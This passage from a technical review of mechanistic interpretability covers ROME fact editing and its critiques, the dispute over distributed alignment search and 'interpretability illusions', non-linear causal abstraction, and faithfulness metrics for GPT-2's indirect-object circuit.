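The limitations section also grew. The preprint had warned mainly that an edited model still guesses plausible falsehoods. The final paper adds that ROME changes one fact at a time, that it is a tool for studying how models store facts rather than for updating them in practice, and that its edits work in only one direction. The claims became more careful between the two versions, but comparing them doesn't show whether a reviewer asked for the changes.

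### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They chose 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at once, and measured what fraction of the lost probability came back. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn, and scored the edit by

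$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

which is 1 if the edited model gives the false answer with certainty. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should score higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

Editing a layer did not work better when causal tracing showed a larger effect there. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. For many facts the tracing effect peaked well away from layer 6, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 worked anyway.

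The disconnection could look larger than it is from these numbers alone, because ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% everywhere except the last layer, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL or another dataset. They also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers.

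Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like causal tracing. They tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had produced under noise. In the task closest to tracing, they added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the correct answer anyway. Across all these tasks and methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained, even though the choice of layer explained less than a third in some cases. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success in the noisy-subject task, but choosing a fixed early or middle layer still worked better than choosing one based on tracing.

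None of this shows that causal tracing was wrong. Tracing identifies which hidden states carry information about the answer, while editing tests where a change to the weights can best alter it. Information builds up over many layers, so a strong change at one layer may override what the others contribute, even if the fact isn't stored there. Hase and colleagues still consider causal tracing informative about the role of the MLPs, and note that it correctly identified the last token of the subject as the best place for ROME to act.

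Hase and colleagues' result even fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact, since edits could then succeed in a layer that the model had not used for that fact. The result shows that a tracing peak is a poor guide to which layer to edit. It also shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer, because edits to other layers succeed too. Hase and colleagues found that many other studies had relied on this kind of evidence, checking a supposed location by changing it and watching the behaviour change.

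"Does Localization Inform Editing?" itself overstates one point. It describes the layers where tracing peaks as the layers where the model stores facts, although its own discussion treats tracing as a measure of the information that hidden states carry. Its experiments show that edits work away from the tracing peak, but not that they work away from where the fact is stored. The paper thanks Meng and Bau for discussing its methods and conclusions.

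### Grammar, synonyms and implied facts

A separate criticism is that the edits change something shallower than knowledge. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined ROME and an earlier method that traces each fact to two to five "knowledge neurons". They applied the earlier method to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those".

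Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually appears with plural nouns, though it is grammatical with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between right and wrong forms. The same search finds neurons for grammar as readily as for facts, so finding neurons for facts is not evidence that the model has a special store of factual knowledge.

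Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on grammatical sentences. They couldn't distinguish the two sites that Meng and colleagues had described, and many factual prompts didn't show the sites clearly either. They also tested how well ROME's edits generalized. After they edited GPT-2 XL to replace "dentist" with "lawyer" in a sentence about treating a toothache, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

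Their other test was for symmetry. After an edit making Rome the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "Italy" is still a true answer. Stronger evidence is that the edited model still named Ottawa as Canada's capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". However, Meng and colleagues had already listed one-way edits among ROME's limitations, so the symmetry failures undermine the preprint's use of "knowing" more than the published claim about associations.

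Niu and colleagues conclude that the theory that MLP weights store facts is "at best, an oversimplification", and that the MLPs hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The failed edits support the first conclusion better than the second. An edit can fail to reach a synonym because the editing method is crude, even if the MLPs do hold knowledge, and the second conclusion also depends on a demanding definition of knowledge. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about the tracing but reject their suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help to control it. They expect that studying attention and whole circuits as well as MLPs will give better control.

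Changing one fact should also change others that follow from it. If an edit moves the computer scientist Watts Humphrey's student days from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing methods succeeded on about 90% of simple paraphrases but only about 50% of such implied facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for implied facts, RippleEdits, and reported that prominent methods often failed to make consistent changes. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, and it tests whether an edit is useful, not where the model stored the original fact. *But is it really in Rome?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warns that ROME is more finicky than it first appears and that readers could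 infer too much from the paper that introduced it.

### A fault in the code

Some ROME edits did far worse damage than missing a synonym. After a single edit, the model might repeat one word endlessly and lose its other abilities. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause first in the mathematics of the method and found none. They then compared the published equation with the official code and found that they differed. In the equation, every key is the average over random preceding texts, k\*. The code used the key from the bare prompt, written k_o here, in two places:

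$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_o}$$

For most facts the two keys are similar and the mismatch does little harm. If they differ greatly, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous.

Gupta and colleagues wrote a corrected version, r-ROME, which uses the averaged key throughout. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the original code had an overall score of 57.5 out of 100 and r-ROME had 80.2. When they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, the scores were 89.3 and 92.2. The fault therefore matters a great deal for repeated editing but hardly affects the single-edit results on which Meng and colleagues based their claims. It doesn't affect causal tracing, which doesn't use this equation.

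Gupta and colleagues make some claims that their own results don't fully support. They write in their abstract that the new code improves both generalisation and specificity. It did for GPT-J, but on GPT-2 XL the paraphrase score fell slightly, from 96.4 to 95.8. They also write that r-ROME allows large-scale editing "without loss of performance", but they acknowledge in their limitations section that performance on other tasks still declines as edits accumulate.

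In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mismatch and explained why only certain facts triggered it. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token has nothing before it, and its hidden states differ sharply from those of later tokens. Its bare key is therefore very unlike the averaged key, which comes from texts where the subject appears later. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for these edits, compared with 9.60 for normal ones. The worst edit raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to 26,085. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity was 71.

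Using consistent keys prevented the collapse, but the edit often failed to insert the new fact. In the cases that had caused collapse, the edit succeeded only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, because the test prompt still began with the subject and so produced the unusual key. Yang and colleagues raised both figures to 100% by also putting random text before the test prompt. This confirms their explanation, but the remedy is awkward because users of the edited model would have to add random text to their prompts too.

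Rerunning the official code would have reproduced the collapse without explaining it. Gupta and colleagues found the cause by checking the code against the equation it was supposed to implement. They also point out that researchers use ROME in interpretability and in attempts to remove information from models, so studies outside model editing may be affected by the same fault.

### Localisation and editing in 2025 and 2026

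*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey that Bau co-wrote with many others, describes individual layers as too coarse a unit for dividing up a network and cites work by Meng and colleagues in support. This differs from the 2022 account, in which a fact could be stored in a single MLP layer. The survey combines its authors' views and doesn't commit each of them to every statement, so this is not a personal retraction by Bau.

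*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* proposes judging a location by the best possible intervention there. This would make editing a fairer test of location, since an edit in the earlier comparisons could fail because the method was poor, even if the location was right. Researchers are also still developing methods for updating implied facts, such as the one in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

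## Interventions on subspaces and the dispute over illusions

Causal tracing and ROME act on whole hidden states or whole MLP layers, but a layer carries many pieces of information at once. Many researchers think a network stores each piece in a direction of its activation space, or in a subspace of a few directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for such directions. DAS starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm a network follows and trains an intervention to find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables.

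### Distributed alignment search

Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "true" if the left and right pairs both match or if neither does. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. On the input (A, A, B, C), only the left pair matches, so the answer is "false". On a second input, (D, E, F, F), the left pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but overwrite its left-pair variable with the value from the second, neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true". If the network holds the same variable in some direction, overwriting that direction should change the network's answer in the same way.

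For a single direction v of length 1, the patch is

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v$$

where h_b is the hidden state on the first input, called the base, and h_s is the hidden state on the second, the source. The patch replaces the amount of v in the hidden state and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone. For larger subspaces, DAS rotates the activation space, swaps the values on a chosen number of the new axes and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the patched network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

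Researchers score the result by interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the matching intervention:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = A(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\big]$$

N is the network, A is the algorithm, and the bracket equals 1 when their answers agree on base b_i after a patch from source s_i. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in N and A. In practice, researchers test only a sample of these.

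Geiger and colleagues reported "perfect alignments" for two kinds of variable, equality and lexical entailment (the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal"). They also found that the entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, so the perfect score had not shown that the network treated entailment as a single variable. The equality representation didn't break down, and they called that "a foundational result". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a version of DAS that also learns the subspace's size.

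The training selects a direction based only on whether patching it changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so the network may not rely on that direction when it runs unpatched.

### A patch that works through an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how the two can differ. Its example is a network that receives a number x, computes three hidden units (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The network therefore returns x through h₃. The results below come from running it on x = 1 and patching various directions from a run on x = 5.

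| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last row is surprising because the patch works perfectly, although its direction combines two units that do nothing when patched separately. The amount of that direction is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state, and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

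Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because its value can't affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs but would change the output if set to another value. The combined direction responds to the input through h₁ and affects the output through h₂. DAS could select this direction because the direction would score as well as h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had proposed that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups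 of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

They measured each patch mainly by the gap d between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. The measure is the fraction of the gap that the patch removes,

$$1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d}$$

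so 0% means no effect, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name. They also split each direction into two perpendicular parts. The null part has no effect on the next computation, because the weights there multiply it to zero, and the row part is the remainder. If a direction works much less well without its null part, it probably resembles the combined direction in the toy network. The results on sentences held out from training were as follows.

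| What they patched | Gap removed | Predictions switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

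Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half the gap, while patching the entire MLP slightly widened it. Removing the direction's null part eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This randomised baseline, similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps, is the best evidence that the search can find an effective direction where the network has stored nothing relevant.

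The residual-stream direction fared much better, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for DAS. They argue that the residual stream is safer to search because all later computation passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch. The match still isn't exact. The trained direction switched more predictions than overwriting the whole residual stream did, and removing its null part lowered the share switched from 74.8% to 63.1%.

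Their second experiment used 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. They trained a separate direction for each pair, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches changed the model's answers, but the effect again disappeared without the null part, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. They proved that each such patch has an equivalent rank-one edit to the weights, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little.

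Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. An MLP's output weights can usually write to any direction of the residual stream, and its input weights preserve most of their input, so an MLP between two communicating components should have both a dormant direction and a disconnected one. They call this argument informal. Their measurements cover two tasks, both in GPT-2 family models.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

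*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and treats the results as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. It argues that the hidden states inputs produce will almost always have some component in the null space, so a good direction may have one too.

To show this, they applied the null-and-row test to h₃, the direction in the toy network that both sides accept as faithful. The row part of h₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion.

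This calculation is flawed because the row part is shorter than 1, and a patch along the line it spans requires a vector of length 1. With the length corrected, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that correcting the length would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network the correction removes it. This doesn't help Makelov and colleagues, because the supposed illusion, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after the same correction. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, (0, 2, 1), so every row part points along it and the test can't distinguish between candidates. Without the correction, the supposed illusion gives 2.6 and looks more faithful than h₃. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

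Wu and colleagues have a better argument about the toy network, which is that it can be understood as copying its input in two different ways. One can describe the same hidden states using three other perpendicular axes, (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1). On these axes, the first carries x to the output, the second varies with x but has no effect, and the third is always zero. The supposed illusion has become the working route, and h₃ is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that the distinction is artificial in this example. Nor can one rule out (3, 2, 1) because the network never reaches that state by itself, since it never reaches (1, 0, 5) either. (Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the states that inputs can produce, which is wrong for the same reason.)

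In GPT-2 there is reason to prefer one description, because attention heads and MLPs are separate components, and making the MLP direction the working route would mean redrawing the boundaries between them. The MLP may still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their argument would then imply such pairs in almost every MLP between two communicating components.

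Wu and colleagues also disputed the size of the effect. GPT-2 completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly, and the MLP direction switched at most 4.2% of its predictions, so they would have read the result as a failed search. Their reproduction found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They objected that the fraction of the gap removed between the two names can be misleading. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, it has removed half the gap without changing any answer.

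That example is unrepresentative of GPT-2, whose average gap of about 3.5 makes the right name roughly 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Removing 46.7% of the gap would reduce this to about 6 times, a real drop in confidence. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads contribute to this circuit's output, so three components with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. Still, someone relying on IIA would not have mistaken the MLP direction for where GPT-2 stores the name's position.

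IIA is less useful for ruling out illusions in the experiment on facts, where the patches did change the answers. Wu and colleagues criticised this experiment because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could fit that pair without representing anything general. They also consider the implied algorithm, "return the source's answer", too trivial to be worth finding. These criticisms are a good reason not to treat the experiment as a test of DAS under normal use. They weaken the explanation of fact editing less, because a ROME edit is also fitted to a single fact.

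Wu and colleagues thanked all three of their critics for comments on a draft and said that their work had advanced the field. By the time ICLR published the criticism later in 2024, Geiger had joined as a co-author, so he signed both the paper with "illusion" in its title and the reply that rejects the word. In the introduction to the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems "strongest when overfitting to a small dataset", which largely accepts the objection about single pairs of facts. The abstract on ICLR's website mentions the location of "the ground truth feature", while the published paper has "a feature", which is safer because the ground truth is hard to establish. They thank their anonymous reviewers but don't identify any changes the reviewers prompted. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking a direction's role by means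 other than its effect on the output.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which assumes that a network encodes each variable in a linear subspace. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, doesn't require this. An algorithm counts as a description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects under some map between them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map φ can be any reversible function. The patch becomes

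$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\varphi(h_b), \varphi(h_s))\big)$$

where "swap" replaces the coordinates of the base that stand for the variable with those of the source.

They proved that, under five assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. No two inputs may produce the same hidden state at any layer. For each possible output, every layer must have a hidden state that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. The network must also solve the task.

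The first two conditions explain much of why the theorem holds. If the hidden state still identifies the input, a complicated enough map can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have and put it in the chosen coordinates. The third condition then lets the reverse map turn any combination of swapped coordinates into a hidden state that produces the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore reproduce the algorithm's behavior whatever the network itself computes.

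Sutter and colleagues defend the assumptions as reasonable. They show that, ignoring numerical rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely keep inputs distinct, and they concede that the assumption about outputs can fail in theory. The theorem is narrower than their abstract's claim that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", because it requires the network to solve the task. The algorithm must therefore give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs. The evidence about networks that can't do the task comes from experiments.

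Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with a non-linear map, a reversible neural network that they trained. They first tested a small network that had almost perfectly learned the equality task described above. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, which seemed to show where the network held its variables. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of their location. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

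They then turned to the task with two names and to Pythia, a family of language models. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. With non-linear maps, IIA reached 100% at every size when the weights were random. After training, it was somewhat lower for the two smallest models, perhaps because their hidden states had become too alike for the map to separate. The largest model started to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage, including before training. Rotations gave nearly perfect scores only once the model was fully trained.

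Sutter and colleagues computed these scores on held-out examples. Wu and colleagues had recommended training DAS on many examples and testing it on new ones, but that precaution doesn't help here, because the non-linear maps pass the test even on networks that have learned nothing. However, the experiments didn't match the theorem in every case. For one algorithm, which copies the first item before doing anything else, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. They also stress that the theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and that such a map may amount to extreme overfitting.

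The result doesn't refute findings obtained with rotations, which behaved quite differently on trained and untrained language models, but it makes those findings conditional on the variable being encoded linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Rotations may miss such variables, but allowing any map lets researchers find whatever they look for, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. They compare this to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a probe may be before it learns the answer by itself. Their results suggest that researchers could partly address the problem by reporting how complex a map has to be to reach a given IIA, and by running the same maps on a network with random weights. In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which a single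 score from the most complex map would have hidden.

### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to use flexible maps. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a general, learnable, reversible map and a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. Lan and colleagues accept that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative, and conclude that auditors should examine an explanation's assumptions as well as its scores. Successful patches can also be hard to interpret when no subspace is trained. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine hidden interactions between components in ordinary activation patching.

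Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state such assumptions in the original paper. For example, patching assumes that the patch doesn't switch on a dormant route, and causal abstraction assumes that the search finds a real correspondence and not a statistical artefact. Their main example is the work of Makelov and colleagues, which they loosely describe as showing that an orthogonal direction "in the same subspace" produced the same change. That description fits the toy network, but in GPT-2 the two directions were in different parts of the model and their effects were far from equal.

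## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and the measurement of faithfulness

Makelov and colleagues tested DAS on sentences about two people that came from an earlier attempt to explain a complete behaviour of a language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) asked how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. They made their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and items. Researchers have since studied Wang and colleagues' circuit more than any other in a language model, and have used it to work out what a faithfulness score measures.

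### Twenty-six attention heads

A simple rule solves the task: list the names in the sentence, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that a group of attention heads implements this rule. They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching changes what one head sends directly to a chosen later component, but not what it sends through other heads.

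In the example, duplicate token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before and pass on its earlier position. Induction heads, which rely on previous token heads, supply the same information by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) in layers 7 and 8 move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

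Two negative name movers work against the ordinary name movers by lowering the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate is a way of hedging. Another eight heads, the backup name movers, mostly copy the name only when the ordinary name movers are missing. The researchers discovered them after switching off all three ordinary name movers and finding that performance fell by only 5%.

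The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, but that figure doesn't count the MLPs, which they left running. Knocking out any one MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these later MLPs left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLPs whose role Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

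### The three scores

To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every attention head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over similar sentences. These sentences contain three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so the average preserves the grammar but carries no information about a repeated name. They had first made the mistake of averaging over the IOI sentences themselves. That average still carried the information that some name was repeated, so the heads that detect repetition seemed unimportant.

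They measured performance by the average gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names. Faithfulness is the circuit's gap F(C) as a percentage of the full model's gap F(M):

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\% = \frac{3.10}{3.56} \times 100\% \approx 87\%$$

The circuit's smaller gap still makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John".

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be missing parts. If a model contains two parallel routes to the answer, either one may be enough to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the full model and checking that the two still behaved alike:

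$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

The difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but it reached 3.09 when the researchers searched for the worst set. That is 87% of the model's original gap, which matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence.

The last criterion, minimality, requires each head to matter at least when certain other heads are missing. Every head changed the gap by at least 1% of its original size. This standard is lenient because 1% of the original gap is less than 0.04, and the researchers could choose a different set of missing heads for each test.

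Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its gap differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit that included those heads, so the naive circuit was more faithful even though they knew it lacked parts. When they knocked out random sets of heads, they could see that the naive circuit was incomplete, but when they searched for the worst set to knock out, both circuits did about equally badly. They say in their introduction that their circuit fails the hardest tests, and their abstract mentions "remaining gaps in our understanding".

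### What the reviewers changed

ICLR published the paper in 2023, and its reviews are public. One critical reviewer objected that the paper described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", but mainly measured whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". GPT-2 small scores the correct name higher in 99.3% of sentences, but gives it an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it scores the answer more strictly.

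The reviewer also questioned averaging the gap, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model's gap is 3.5 on each of two sentences, and the circuit's is 7 on one and 0 on the other. Both averages are 3.5, although the circuit is off by 3.5 on each sentence.

The programme chairs asked for a more critical discussion of limitations and for changes to the wording wherever the paper overclaimed. A researcher who helped with the authors' replies later recalled that this reviewer had led the authors to clarify the definition of the task at a late stage, and that the review process had considerably weakened other strong claims. The evidence that peer review corrected an overclaim is stronger here than for the ROME paper, where the wording changed but the reason is unclear.

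The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on ICLR's website seems to contain some earlier wording. It mentions 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning", while the preprint of November 2022 mentions 26 heads and omits the phrase. The omission was sensible. When Wang and colleagues also repeated the correct name, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. The model apparently relies on which name is repeated and doesn't work out who is receiving the drink.

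### How the method moves the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by knocking out whole heads. Miller and colleagues knocked out connections instead and got much higher scores. When they used the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did. This worried them because that version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ignored the specified positions and knocked out the connections outside the circuit at every token. Scores also tended to fall when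 they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average across sentences, though the difference was not statistically significant when they knocked out connections. Scores rose with the number of sentences in the average, and were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

The order of the arithmetic also affected the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps and then took the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's, but one can also take the ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. If the model's gaps on two sentences are 1 and 6 and the circuit's are 2 and 3, the first method gives 2.5/3.5, or 71%, and the second gives the average of 200% and 50%, or 125%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

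The scores for individual sentences also varied widely, which supports the reviewer's objection to averages. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are probably weak evidence about the circuit, since the ratio becomes very large whenever the model itself barely favors one name over the other. The wide middle range is harder to dismiss. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst cases as well as averages.

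They argue that some of this variation is unavoidable because the knockout method partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer, built from a known program, that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it seems essential if the activation is set to zero, because that destroys the positions. Earlier researchers had marked three circuit-finding programs as partly wrong on this model because the answer key was based on zeroing activations, while the programs swapped in activations from other inputs. All three programs scored perfectly against a key based on the same method they used.

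In the same way, replacing activations with their average over sentences with three names leaves GPT-2 the information that a name should come next, so the IOI circuit only has to determine which one. If the activations were replaced with zeros, the circuit would also have to include the components that determine that a name is needed. This justifies different scores for different knockouts, but not a score that depends on when one takes the average. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using the constant that least damages the model's performance as a standard replacement. This standard would make studies easier to compare, though researchers would still have to decide what counts as part of the task.

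Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, also obtained lower scores when he tested it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that follows separate paths through the network and replaces the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. The circuit kept 50% of the model's gap when he left the MLPs alone, and 22% when he also restricted the paths through them. He attributed the drop from 87% to the harsher replacement and the focus on paths. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not by enough to "strongly question the claims from the paper".

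### Statistical tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without knowing how other circuits would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supplied comparisons for six published circuits, two of them built into artificial models and four discovered in trained ones. They first set three demanding tests. For equivalence, the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half the inputs:

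$$\left|P(\text{circuit beats model}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

Independence requires that the performance of what remains after removing the circuit be unrelated to the original model's performance. Minimality requires that removing any connection from the circuit matter more than removing one from a randomly added path.

The artificial circuits passed all three tests, while the IOI circuit failed them all. The IOI circuit beat the full model on 24% of inputs, which is outside the permitted range of 40% to 60% but was the best result among the four discovered circuits. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness. Removing more sometimes improved faithfulness and sometimes worsened it, perhaps because some heads work against the right answer.

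The circuit's failure on the equivalence test adds little to what Wang and colleagues had reported. A circuit that falls slightly short on most sentences will fail this test, and they had already reported an average shortfall of 13%. The failure on minimality is more informative. Wang and colleagues had tested heads and found that each of them had some effect, but a head can be useful even if several of its connections are not.

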